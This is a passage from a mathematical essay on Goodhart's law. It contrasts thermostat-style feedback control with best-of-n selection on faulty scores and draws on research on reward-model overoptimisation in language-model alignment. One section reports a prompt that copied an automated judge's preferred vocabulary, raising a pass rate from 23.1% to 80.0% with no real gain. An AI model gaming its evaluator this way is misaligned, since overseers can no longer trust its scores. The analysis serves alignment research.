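The steady-state formulas hold only when d and e change slowly. When Kennaway repeated the simulations with disturbances that changed ten times faster than the controller could settle, the pattern of correlations was completely different, and in some versions the controller's output correlated with nothing. If a controller can't respond to a sensor error in time, it doesn't pass that error on to the true state.

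Schuster points out that a controller needs a large loop gain, L, to reject disturbances and follow the reference, but a small one to keep measurement noise out of the plant. Designers can meet both needs by making the gain high for slow changes and low for rapid ones. In one of Schuster's examples, the largest expected disturbance would produce an error 100 times the permitted size without control. Its effect is too large to ignore up to a frequency of about 10 radians per second, so the loop has to act up to roughly that frequency. Schuster advises against going further, because higher gain would make the loop more sensitive to noise and bring it closer to instability.

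A filter on the sensor has a similar effect. *Controller Design* includes such a filter in its equations and shows that it multiplies the loop gain wherever the noise enters. The filter passes slow signals unchanged and weakens fast ones, so it removes the flicker in a thermometer's signal but does not correct a thermometer that always reads 2 degrees high. That error is as slow as the slowest change in the weather, so any gain high enough to correct for the weather also carries the error into the room's temperature. In Åström's terms, T is typically 1 at zero frequency, so a constant sensor error passes into the true state in full.

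Designers can't avoid the problem by raising the gain at every frequency. If the plant takes a time λ to respond, Kennaway's controller is stable only with a gain below about 1/λ. Åström describes a further limit, the "water-bed effect", in which reducing the sensitivity to disturbances at one frequency tends to increase it at another.

Integral action brings a loop to the high-gain limit, x = r − e, without high gain for fast signals, because a stable loop with integral action can only come to rest when the reading equals the reference. Åström calls this the "magic" of integral action and proves it by contradiction in a single line. Integral action is very common in industrial controllers, so many real loops settle at this limit.

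### Drift

Many sensors also become less accurate with age. Suppose a thermometer's error starts at zero and grows at a constant rate, so that e = kt, where t is the time since its last calibration. Suppose too that the controller has integral action, changing its output at a rate g(r − y), and that the undisturbed level stays constant. The consequences can again be derived directly from the loop equations.

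The reading is y = d + u + kt, where u is the controller's contribution to the temperature. It therefore changes at the rate g(r − y) + k, and stops changing when y = r + k/g. Subtracting the sensor's error gives the true state:

x = r + k/g − kt.

The display shows a constant offset of k/g, while the true temperature falls by k per unit of time. If the sensor drifts upwards by 0.1 degrees a month and g is 1 per hour, the display is off by about a ten-thousandth of a degree, but after two years the room is 2.4 degrees too cold. Adding a second integrator to the controller would remove even this offset from the display.

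With no control, the drift would all appear in the display, which would climb by k per unit time while the room's temperature stayed the same. With a proportional gain of 9, the display would climb at a tenth of that rate and the room would cool at nine-tenths of it. So the better the controller, the harder the drift is to see from the display. The drift also gradually lowers the heating bill, because the equipment does less work as the room cools, but the weather changes the bill by much more.

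Sensor drift is the simplest way for a control loop to end up arbitrarily far from its goal while the reading stays normal. At each moment, the harm is still limited as it would be for a constant error of the same size, but that limit rises as the error grows. Even at higher gain, the gap grows no faster than the drift rate, k. The danger increases with running time, so the usual remedy is to recalibrate the sensor against a better one at regular intervals. If a sensor drifts by 0.1 degrees a month and its owner can tolerate an error of half a degree, it needs recalibrating every five months.

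### When the goal is something else

So far the sensor has measured the thing people wanted, with some error. But people often want something that nobody can measure in time to act on it. A marathon runner wants the shortest possible finishing time but only learns it at the finish, so the runner has to control some other quantity along the way and hope that this leads to a short finishing time.

Skogestad (2000), in *Plantwide control*, developed a theory of how to choose that quantity, mainly for chemical plants. The designer first writes down a cost, J, which depends on the plant's inputs and on disturbances. Each disturbance has a lowest achievable cost, Jopt, and the loss is J − Jopt. In principle a computer could recalculate the best inputs after every disturbance, but it would need a detailed and accurate model. Skogestad instead looks for variables that the plant can hold constant.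 If the resulting loss is acceptable, Skogestad calls the arrangement self-optimising control. In baking, for example, holding the oven at the recipe's temperature for the recipe's time usually produces a good cake.

*Near-optimal operation by self-optimizing control* (Skogestad, 2004) applies the idea to marathon running. A 100-metre sprinter's best policy is maximum effort throughout, but a marathon runner has to choose a level of effort. Staying a metre behind the leader fails if the leader is too fast, and is impossible for someone running alone. Holding a constant heart rate is better than holding a constant speed on hills, because the runner then slows down on the climbs without calculating anything.

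Heart rate is a proxy for good pacing, but a higher heart rate doesn't mean better pacing. The same is true of many performance indicators in business. Skogestad notes that the best value for indicators such as employees or research spending per unit produced is usually somewhere in the middle, though managers may be tempted to minimise them. He adds that firms typically find this value by comparing themselves with successful competitors.

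Holding a variable constant can cause a loss for two reasons. Disturbances can change the variable's best value, making the reference wrong; Skogestad calls this the setpoint error. Sensor error or poor control can also make the actual value differ from the reference, which is called the implementation error. In the thermostat examples, the reference was always right and only the implementation error mattered. A runner can have both errors, since the best heart rate may change with the heat of the day and the monitor may be wrong.

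The two errors add up to the total distance between the variable and its best value. If G is the amount by which the variable changes for each unit of input, then near the optimum

loss ≈ ½ × J″ × (total error / G)²,

where J″ measures how sharply the cost curves upwards as the input moves away from its best value. Because the error is squared, small errors cost very little. If running with a heart rate 5 beats too low cost someone 30 seconds, then 10 beats too low would cost about 2 minutes.

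Skogestad derives four requirements for a good variable:

1. Its best value should hardly change when disturbances occur.
2. It should be easy to measure and control accurately.
3. It should respond strongly to the inputs, which is the same as saying that the cost should be flat around its best value.
4. If there are several such variables, they should not be closely correlated with one another.

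Heart rate does reasonably well on the first three. Controlling the sum of the three fractions in a mixture of three substances is an absurd example that shows why they all matter. The sum is always 1, so no disturbance can change its best value, but it is useless for control because no input can change the sum either.

The requirements can conflict, as in Skogestad's toy example. The objective is to minimize (u − d)², so the best input u always equals the disturbance d, which can range from −1 to 1. The controller can hold any one of three candidate variables at zero, each with an implementation error of up to 1.

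| Variable held at zero | Worst loss from disturbance alone | Worst loss from implementation error alone | Worst loss from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1(u − d) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20u | 1 | 0.0025 | 1.10 |
| 10u − 5d | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

The variable 0.1(u − d) is zero exactly when the cost is at its minimum, so it would be the best proxy if the sensor were exact. But it barely responds to the input, so a measurement error of 1 throws the input off by 10. The variable 20u contains no information about the disturbance, yet it is still far better. The best choice, 10u − 5d, tracks the goal only partly but responds strongly to the input.

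The goal itself can be the worst variable to control. In Skogestad's reactor example, substance A turns into the product, B, which then turns into C. The proportion of B is highest when the mixture spends long enough in the tank for B to form, but not so long that much of it turns into C. Under normal conditions the highest achievable proportion of B is 20%, so an operator might set a controller to hold it there. But when the proportion of A in the feed falls from 80% to 60%, the highest achievable proportion of B falls to 15%. No setting of the tank can then reach 20%, and a controller with integral action would keep changing the setting. Holding the average time in the tank constant instead gives an average loss of only 0.1 percentage points of B across the disturbances and measurement errors that Skogestad considers.

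That result depends on the details of the plant. When the feed contains B instead of C, the ranking of the candidates almost reverses, and the best policy is to hold the concentration of A constant. Skogestad admits that this change isn't easy to explain physically, and recommends calculating the losses instead of relying on intuition.

Combining measurements can reduce the loss further. For small disturbances and exact sensors, some combination gives zero loss if there are at least as many independent measurements as free inputs and disturbances together. In a petrol-blending example with one free input and one disturbance, holding the flow of one ingredient constant made the recipe impossible when the octane rating of another rose from 95 to 97. Holding a suitable combination of two flows constant gave zero loss. A central bank that targets only inflation has one measurement but many disturbances,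 including oil prices, wars, new technology and the mood of consumers, and Skogestad thinks this approach is unlikely to always be close to optimal. Real sensors rule out zero loss because each sensor's error counts as another disturbance, which would need another measurement with its own error.

Self-optimising control is the best case for controlling a proxy. The controller holds the proxy at a chosen value rather than maximising it, and designers choose both the variable and the value so that ordinary errors have little effect on performance. Tighter control then removes most of the implementation error. Only the part due to the sensor remains, along with any setpoint error that disturbances cause.

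This protection holds only near the conditions the designer considered. In the reactor, Skogestad found that the size of the loss generally does not indicate that a disturbance is about to make the reference impossible to reach. Losses can be small until control fails.

No choice of controlled variable protects against a change in what people want, either. If the price of a product doubles, the most profitable way to run the plant may change, but no temperature, flow or concentration changes with it. Skogestad concludes that no controlled variable can correct for prices by itself. Someone has to work out the new best value and change the reference.

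## Statistics of one-shot selection

Unlike a plant controller, best-of-n selection has no target value at which it stops. Suppose an employer tests n applicants and hires the top scorer. Each applicant has a true ability, x, and a test score, y = x + e, where e is the error from luck, nerves and badly chosen questions.

### The winner's reading gap

Suppose each score is the sum of ability and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean zero, with variances Vx and Ve. Scores then have variance Vx + Ve. The highest of n scores is on average m(n)√(Vx + Ve), where m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws.

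For normal variables like these, the expected error of an applicant who scores y is y multiplied by the error's share of the variance, Ve/(Vx + Ve). This applies to the winner too, because winning depends only on the scores. On average, therefore:

reading gap of the winner = m(n)Ve / √(Vx + Ve)

true value of the winner = m(n)Vx / √(Vx + Ve)

m(n) has no general exact formula. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares several approximations and gives √(2 ln n) as a simple upper bound. The bound is too high for small pools, but it shows how slowly the maximum grows. Both variances are 1 in the table. The last column gives the KL divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the distribution of outcomes.

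| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Reading gap | Best true value in the pool | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 5.91 |

The reading gap and the winner's true value both grow with the pool. Half of the winner's score is error whether there are 10 candidates or 1,000, but a larger pool still produces a better employee on average, so there is no overoptimisation. The goal shortfall shrinks as the pool grows if the employer wanted someone who meets a fixed standard, such as an ability of 3. If the employer wanted the best applicant in the pool, the shortfall rises from 0.45 at n = 10 to 0.95 at n = 1,000, because the top scorer becomes less likely to be that applicant.

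The test is unbiased, meaning each applicant's error is zero on average, but the employer is still disappointed because high scorers tend to be people whose errors were positive. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, though they credit earlier researchers in finance and management with noticing it. In the purest case, all the options are equally good, so Vx = 0 and the winner's whole score is error. For this case, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook that puts the average disappointment at about 0.85 standard deviations of the error with 3 options and about 2 with 30.

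### Selection measured by KL divergence

The number of candidates measures the pressure only for a filter, whereas KL divergence also works for trained systems. It is the logarithm of how much more probable the process makes an outcome, averaged over the outcomes it produces. To find it for best-of-n, rank every possible candidate by score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A random candidate is equally likely to have any rank, while the winner's rank, u, has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) over winners is

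KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many researchers had treated as always exact, is an upper bound. In their counterexample, a system has two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to appear twice in the pool, as with job applicants or long written answers.

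KL divergence measures how strongly an employer selects, whether or not the selection criterion tracks quality. Hiring the applicant with the highest passport number gives the same divergence as hiring the one with the highest score on a perfect test, if the pools are the same size. For a large pool of n applicants, the divergence is close to ln n − 1, so in the normal model the true value and the gap between the reading and the true value both grow roughly as the square root of the divergence.

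### Errors with heavy tails

Rare, large errors change the result of selection. Suppose ability has a standard deviation of 1 point and a test measures it exactly, except that a marking fault adds 10 points to one score in every thousand. A faulty score is then higher than almost any correct one.

| Candidates | Chance of a faulty score in the pool | Winner's true value | Reading gap |
|---|---|---|---|
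| 10 | 1% | 1.52 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.37 | 6.32 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 1.50 | 10.00 |

Increasing the pool from 100 candidates to 1,000 is overoptimisation because it raises the winner's expected score but lowers the winner's expected ability. Expected ability recovers slightly at 10,000 because the pool then contains about ten candidates with faulty scores, and the winner is the ablest of them.

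That recovery depends on the fault always adding the same amount. With a heavy-tailed error, the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, so larger pools tend to contain ever larger errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, takes true values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and adds different kinds of independent error. With exponential errors, which lie on the border between light and heavy tails, stricter selection improves the true value up to a point and then makes no difference. With power-law errors, the true value rises, then falls back to the average of an unselected candidate.

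The fall happens because, when a power-law error exceeds a threshold, the expected excess is proportional to the threshold. A weak candidate needs a bigger error than a strong one to reach a high score, so it overshoots that score by more on average. Among the top scorers, the weaker candidates therefore have higher scores on average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that even when the correlation between score and true value is 0.99, it can be harmful to select more strictly than the top 14%, or roughly the best of seven. Selecting the top 1% safely would need a correlation of 0.99995. Both figures rest on the assumption that true values have a ceiling. When true values follow a power law, as the score's errors do, the harm starts much later. In one example it starts at about the top one in four million, while the rule behind the earlier figures would have given one in 256. If true values have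 a heavier tail than the errors, high scores become more informative as selection gets stricter.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general version for independent errors. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the expected true value of accepted candidates approaches the average for all candidates as the cutoff score rises. If the error's tail is light enough and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit. They also examined two reward models, programs trained to score text as people would. One model's scores for 16,000 generated answers looked approximately normal, which suggests that its errors also have light tails. But the light-tail result requires errors to be independent of true values, and Kwa and colleagues think that real errors probably are not.

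### Errors that depend on the true value

Without independence, even normal distributions can produce overoptimisation. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers questions whose answers are either right or wrong. Suppose the scores are normal within each group, and right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. Picking the best of a few answers then helps, while picking the best of a great many tends to find a wrong answer with a freak score. The two effects balance at around

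n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / 2(σw − σc)²],

where μc and σc are the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' scores, and μw and σw are those of the wrong answers' scores. If correct answers score 2 points higher on average and the standard deviations are 1 for correct and 1.5 for wrong answers, n* is about 3,000. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 2, it is about 7.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and classify cases by what happens to the expected true value as selection on the score becomes ever stricter. In the benign form, the score loses its correlation with the true value among the top scorers, but the expected true value still approaches its maximum. In the weak form, the expected true value stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum. The employer's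 test with normal errors is benign. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" for any negative correlation among the top scorers, so the power-law case above is strong by their definition but weak by Majka and El-Mhamdi's.

If x and e are jointly normal with covariance c, the expected true value of candidates who score above a high threshold s is about

s(Vx + c) / (Vx + Ve + 2c).

Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if true values vary more than errors, the outcome is benign whatever their covariance c. If errors vary more, a sufficiently negative c makes Vx + c negative, and selection does harm from the second candidate onwards. But Vx + c is also the covariance between score and true value, so in that case the score was already a bad measure before selection. When true values and errors are jointly normal, selection therefore can't turn a good measure into a bad one.

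With other distributions, strict selection can drive the expected true value to zero, the lowest possible. This happens in the paper's strong example, where true values follow an exponential distribution, errors follow a power law, and large errors tend to go with small true values. The expected true value approaches zero faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of what one would expect from the results for independent errors.

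The effect of selection also depends on which outputs the score gets wrong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates best-of-n exactly for a system with a handful of possible outputs and an average true reward of 0.31. With one faulty score, the true reward rises to about 0.68 as n grows, then falls towards 0.10. With another, whose largest error is on an output that was already common, selection lowers the true reward from the start.

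El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which the errors come from a wrong assumption about people. They simulated a recommendation algorithm with one adjustable setting and a user whose tastes drift towards what the algorithm has shown. The measure underestimated this drift but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal across random settings. Out of 100,000 settings, the one that scored highest on the measure got 61,099 on it and 986 on the goal. Another setting would have scored 56,539 on the goal.

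### How much a learned score can deliver

All these results take the errors as given. If a score comes from a model trained on people's preferences, its errors depend on how much preference data the model was trained on. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ask how much true value such a score can add.

In their model, the possible responses have independent, normally distributed true values with standard deviation σ, and any given prompt makes a random fraction p of them admissible. The data consist of M comparisons, each recording which of two responses is better. The system that chooses a response can move a KL divergence of at most K away from a base system that ignores quality. Its expected gain in true value over the base system then satisfies

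gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof bounds the gain in two ways, one of which uses the divergence K from the base system. The true value of a response chosen by the base system is normally distributed with variance σ². A standard inequality then implies that a divergence of K can raise the average true value by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

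The other bound depends on the number of comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which at most 2pM are admissible on average. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. Even someone who knew the true value of every compared response could do no better than pick the best admissible one. The expected maximum of about 2pM normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), by essentially the same argument that bounds m(n) above by √(2 ln n).

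Aouad and colleagues also show that a system can come within a factor of about √2 of this bound when M and K are large. Comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses gives a complete ranking of the set, and choosing from that ranking achieves this factor even when some comparisons are wrong.

The formula implies that letting K grow faster than ln(pM) has little benefit, so in best-of-n, n should not be much larger than pM. It also implies that data has steeply diminishing returns. Doubling the limit requires raising the number of relevant comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million.

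The bound limits the gain, but it doesn't predict the fall in true value under further pressure that Gao and colleagues had found in experiments in 2023. In the construction that comes close to the limit, the score is the best possible estimate of true value given the data. Selecting on such a score cannot overoptimise, but ordinary trained scores don't have this guarantee.

To test the formula, the researchers treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This judge compared pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and smaller models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned to score responses by training on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. The researchers then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest true gain that each small model reached at any n. They repeated the analysis with a smoother method that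 reweights all the responses by their scores, and with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the judge's preference.

A straight line in √(ln M) explained between 97.0% and 99.2% of the variation in peak gains with clean labels, and between 94.7% and 96.3% with noisy ones. For the smallest model with clean labels and best-of-n, it explained 99.2%, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. These fits are strong evidence that the gain grows very slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest model with noisy labels, ln M fitted slightly better than √(ln M), while √(ln M) fitted better for the larger models with clean labels.

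The judge's scores were not quite normal, which suggests that the relationship doesn't depend closely on normality. But finding each peak required the judge's scores on the new prompts, so someone using only the learned score would not know where to stop.

### Correcting the winner's score

In the normal model, the reading gap is predictable, so the employer can subtract it. The best estimate of an applicant's ability is the score multiplied by Vx/(Vx + Ve), or half the score when the two variances are equal. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards the average. Smith and Winkler recommend the general Bayesian version, which combines each estimate with prior beliefs about the true values before anyone chooses.

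If every score is equally reliable, shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged, so the employer hires the same person but expects less of them. Shrinkage can change the decision when some scores are more reliable than others. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins. One has a reliable label of 50. The other nine each contain 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of these labels is 60. The box labelled 50 is therefore the better choice.

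The correction requires the right error distribution. In the marking-fault example, an analyst who knew about the fault would subtract 10 from any score near 10. With 1,000 candidates, this would raise the winner's expected ability from 1.37 to 3.24. An analyst who knew only that the errors had a variance of 0.1, and assumed they were normal, would multiply every score by 0.91. That analyst would hire the same person as with uncorrected scores, and would usually expect an ability of about 9.

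*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulations. Shrinkage was optimal when the assumed distribution of true effects was correct. When the assumed average was too low, shrinkage reduced the estimates too much and performed worse as the true effects grew.

Past data may not reveal the error distribution either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model predicts historical outcomes almost perfectly, yet none of the benefit it predicts for the chosen treatment is real. Choosing the treatment with the best prediction leads to the cases where the model is badly wrong, which are too rare in the historical data to affect its average accuracy. The *AISC team report* similarly argues that the ideal Bayesian correction is out of reach in practice because the best-looking actions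 usually lie away from the data, where the answer depends heavily on the prior. Demski once wrote that Bayesian methods overcome the ordinary disappointment caused by random error, but withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*

One can still reduce selection pressure without a reliable error distribution. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) study a version of best-of-n that chooses randomly among the candidates, favouring those with higher scores. They find that this reduces overoptimisation, especially when the score is a poor measure of true value. *Whether or Where?* (2026) instead sets the number of candidates by measuring how true value changes with score rank within a pool, using candidates whose true value is known.

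## Selection and feedback compared on the same faulty measure

An employer choosing among applicants wants the highest score available, while a thermostat has to bring a reading to a set value and keep it there. To compare selection with control, we need one task that both can do with the same sensor error.

### One room or many

Suppose a tenant wants a room at 20°C in a large building where every room settles at its own temperature and has its own thermometer. The tenant can use selection, walking round until a thermometer reads 20 and renting that room. Or the tenant can use feedback, renting the first free room and installing a controller with integral action, which heats or cools the room until the thermometer reads 20. The reading is 20 in both cases, so any difference in comfort comes from how the tenant obtained it.

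Let the rooms' temperatures be normally distributed with average μ and variance Vx, and let the thermometers' errors be normal and independent, with average zero and variance Ve. Among rooms that read r, the true temperature has variance VxVe/(Vx + Ve). Its average is also off target, in the direction of μ, by a fraction Ve/(Vx + Ve) of the distance from r to μ. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the true temperature and the target, is the variance plus the square of that bias:

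selection: VxVe/(Vx + Ve) + [(r − μ)Ve/(Vx + Ve)]²

By the loop equation, the controlled room settles at r − e, whatever its temperature was before:

control: Ve

If both variances are 1 and the rooms average 20°C, selection has a mean squared error of 0.5 and control has 1. A thermometer that reads 2 degrees high can show 20 only in a room at 18, and rooms at 18 are uncommon, so few of the rooms that read 20 have errors that large. But if the tenant's one room has such a thermometer, the equipment will cool the room to 18, however uncommon that temperature is among the other rooms.

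The advantage reverses when most rooms are far from the target. Setting the two expressions equal shows that control is better when (r − μ)² is greater than Vx + Ve, which means the rooms' average is more than one standard deviation of the readings from the target. That distance is 1.41 degrees when both variances are 1. The last column of the table is for a proportional loop, with its best gain in brackets.

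| Distance from the rooms' average to the target | Selecting a room that reads 20 | Tight control | Proportional loop at its best gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 (gain 1) |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.67 (gain 2) |
| 1.41 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.75 (gain 3) |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.83 (gain 5) |
| 3 | 2.75 | 1 | 0.91 (gain 10) |

Searching also takes longer when suitable rooms are rare. The thermometer reads within a tenth of a degree of 20 in about 1 room in 18 if the average is 20, but in only about 1 in 168 if the average is 17.

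The last column shows that a loop at its best gain never does worse than selecting a room that reads 20, so feedback itself does not cause the larger error under tight control. The loop does at least as well because it stops correcting before the reading reaches 20, which gives the reading only partial weight. A tenant who knows the averages and variances can do better still by either method. If the rooms average 18, the tenant can look for a room that reads 22, or use a loop with a gain of 1 and a setpoint of 22. Both methods then give an average of 20 and a mean squared error of 0.5.

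Selection also loses its advantage if the errors don't vary across the pool. Suppose the tenant carries one thermometer from room to room, and it always reads 2 degrees high. The room that reads 20 will be at 18, as it would be under tight control. The squared error, averaged over all the thermometers the tenant might own, is Ve in both cases.

### Errors in samples and errors in settings

Statisticians call the errors in these two situations classical and Berkson errors. Sherlock, Boon and colleagues explain in *Does Timing Matter?* (2026) that with classical errors, the readings scatter around the true values, as when a nurse measures one patient's blood pressure several times. With Berkson errors, the true values scatter around an assigned value, such as the planned dose in an experiment. In 1950, the statistician Joseph Berkson showed that errors in sampled readings bias the slope of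 a fitted line, but errors in a reading the experimenter controls do not.

The lecture notes *Highlights / Key Concepts in NKNW4 Chapter 4* (1999) illustrate the bias with the ages of 40 students. Each recorded age is 5 years too high or too low, at random. When the lecturer plots the students' true ages 13 years later against the recorded ones, the slope is 0.51 instead of 1. According to the fitted line, a student recorded as 20 has since aged nearly 19 years, and one recorded as 40 has aged less than 9. The notes give a thermostat set to 22°C as their example of a Berkson error.

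The right way to correct a reading depends on whether it was selected or controlled by feedback. An employer should shrink a high test score towards the average, but a tenant shouldn't do this with the reading in a tightly controlled room, because the equipment has already removed the influence of the room's original temperature. If the thermometers' errors average zero, rooms held at a reading of 20 degrees are at 20 degrees on average.

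This is a problem for attempts to model all optimisation in the same way. Majka and El-Mhamdi call their model of Goodhart's law mechanism-agnostic because it represents optimisation by considering only cases where the proxy exceeds a threshold, regardless of how it got that high. But two rooms with the same reading can have different expected errors, depending on whether the tenant chose a room that already had that reading or acted to produce it. A model that only selects among existing cases describes only the room the tenant chose.

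The effect of a measurement error also depends on how the process uses the reading. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that best-of-n can't lower the average true reward if the score is the true reward plus a constant, because the constant doesn't change the ranking. But if a thermostat's sensor is off by a constant, the thermostat holds the room away from the set temperature by the same amount.

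### One round of selection or several

Repeated selection is more like control than a single round of selection is, because each round starts from the result of the last. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution as an important case, since each generation's likely states depend on which states were selected in the previous generation.

Suppose a breeder wants sweeter tomatoes but scores plants by the sum of sweetness and redness, so redness is the error in the score. Each plant can produce seedlings by itself, and their sweetness and redness vary independently around the parent's values with a standard deviation of 1. The breeder grows ten seedlings, keeps the highest scorer as the next parent, and does this five times. The table compares the result with growing 50 seedlings from the original plant and choosing the highest scorer once.

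| Procedure | Winner's score | True value | Reading gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One best-of-50 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Five rounds of best-of-10, error inherited | 10.9 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Five rounds of best-of-10, new error each round | 6.5 | 5.4 | 1.1 |

Each round adds about 1.09 to both sweetness and redness, so five rounds produce much sweeter plants and a much larger reading gap than a single selection from the same number of seedlings. Error still makes up half of the score. In the last row, the error is luck in the measurement, which seedlings don't inherit, so the breeder keeps all the gains in sweetness and only the last round's luck remains in the score.

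Inherited errors also occur in language-model systems, where a reusable prompt can carry them from one task to the next. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports that changing one such prompt raised the pass rate on one of an automated judge's checks from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

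Five rounds also take the breeder much further than a single pass could. To find a seedling that scores 10.9 among the original plant's offspring, the breeder would have to grow tens of trillions of them. The calculation assumes that the score still equals sweetness plus redness at that level, but the breeder can't check this at the start because no plants score that high yet.

A thermostat's errors don't accumulate in this way, even over thousands of corrections. Each correction depends on the difference between the reading and the reference, so the corrections shrink as the reading approaches the reference. The breeder has no reference and looks for a higher score in every round.

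### What makes each gap grow

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) notes that the outcome of strict selection depends on how heavy the error's tail is relative to the goal's. Feedback at a fixed reference has no such dependence, because the loop responds to whatever error its own sensor has rather than searching a pool for large errors. The table compares what widens the gaps in each process.

| Change | Choosing the top scorer once | Holding a reading at a reference |
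|---|---|---|
| More pressure, with independent normal errors | Reading gap grows with the pool, roughly as √(ln n), and so does the true value | Reading gap stays the same, and the shortfall approaches the size of the error |
| Heavier error tails | Larger pools contain larger errors, and the true value can fall back to the average | Large errors reach the true state if they last long enough, but higher gain doesn't make them more common |
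| Sensor drift | No effect if the scoring happens all at once | Reading gap grows for as long as the sensor drifts |
| Changed conditions | No effect until somebody uses the winner in the new conditions | The reference may become wrong, so the shortfall grows while the reading looks normal |
| Error that depends on the process's own actions | No effect unless candidates react to the scoring | Reading gap grows with the controller's effort |

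The last row is the only one in which stronger control widens the reading gap by itself. Suppose a thermostat is above a vent, and each degree that the heating adds to the room adds an extra quarter of a degree to the reading. The room would be at 10°C without heating, and the reference is 20°C. At a gain of 1, the heating warms the room by 4.4 degrees to 14.4°C, and the reading gap is 1.1 degrees. With integral action, it warms the room by 8 degrees to 18°C, and the gap is 2 degrees. The stronger control widens the reading gap but reduces the goal shortfall. If the unheated room would be at 0°C, integral action warms it to 16°C and leaves a gap of 4 degrees.

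### Why there is no common unit of pressure

Comparing how fast two processes separate the proxy from the goal requires a unit of pressure that applies to both. The number of candidates can't be that unit, because a thermostat in a single room doesn't select among candidates.

Gain and running time both matter for the thermostat, but they aren't interchangeable. If the sensor drifts, raising the gain from 9 to 99 increases the share of the drift that reaches the room from 90% to 99%, while running for two years instead of one doubles the drift itself. Time doesn't measure pressure in a search either. David Manheim points out in the blog series *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* that a long search may only mean that the search method is inefficient.

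KL divergence looks more promising because it applies to any process that changes a probability distribution. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes that in earlier experiments, reward rose as the square root of KL divergence for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its outputs. Although the two curves have the same shape, reinforcement learning usually needs far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same score, partly because training can change a model in ways that don't affect the score.

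The divergence also depends on the baseline. After five generations of selection, the distribution of the tomatoes' scores has a KL divergence of about 6 from the distribution after five generations of random breeding, but about 30 from the first generation's distribution. Demski had raised this problem for controllers, whose baseline is a matter of judgement.

For a thermostat, the answer also depends on which variable we measure. In the changeable climate from earlier, the undisturbed temperature has a standard deviation of 6 degrees and the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 2. Integral action holds the reading at a single value, so the KL divergence of the readings from their original distribution is infinite. For the true temperature it is only about 0.65, and for the sensor's errors it is zero.

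*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* proves that if the errors all lie within a range of width M, a KL divergence of K can change the average reading gap by at most M√(K/2). For the thermostat, K is infinite, so the bound sets no limit. When K is finite, the bound is still only an upper limit, and a process that can move further from the starting distribution may have a smaller largest possible gap. In the paper's example, three equally likely outputs are all worthless, but one scores 1 while the others score 0. One process can move up to 0.280 from the starting distribution, but only away from the overrated output, so its gap can never exceed the initial one-third. Another can move only 0.013, but towards the overrated output, and its gap can reach 0.4.

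### A small model with every number known

Vansh Wahi's paper calculates the earlier best-of-n results in a model that also covers two other ways of optimising a faulty score. In the model, a system produces one of five outputs, and the score has two versions with faults in different places.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
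| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

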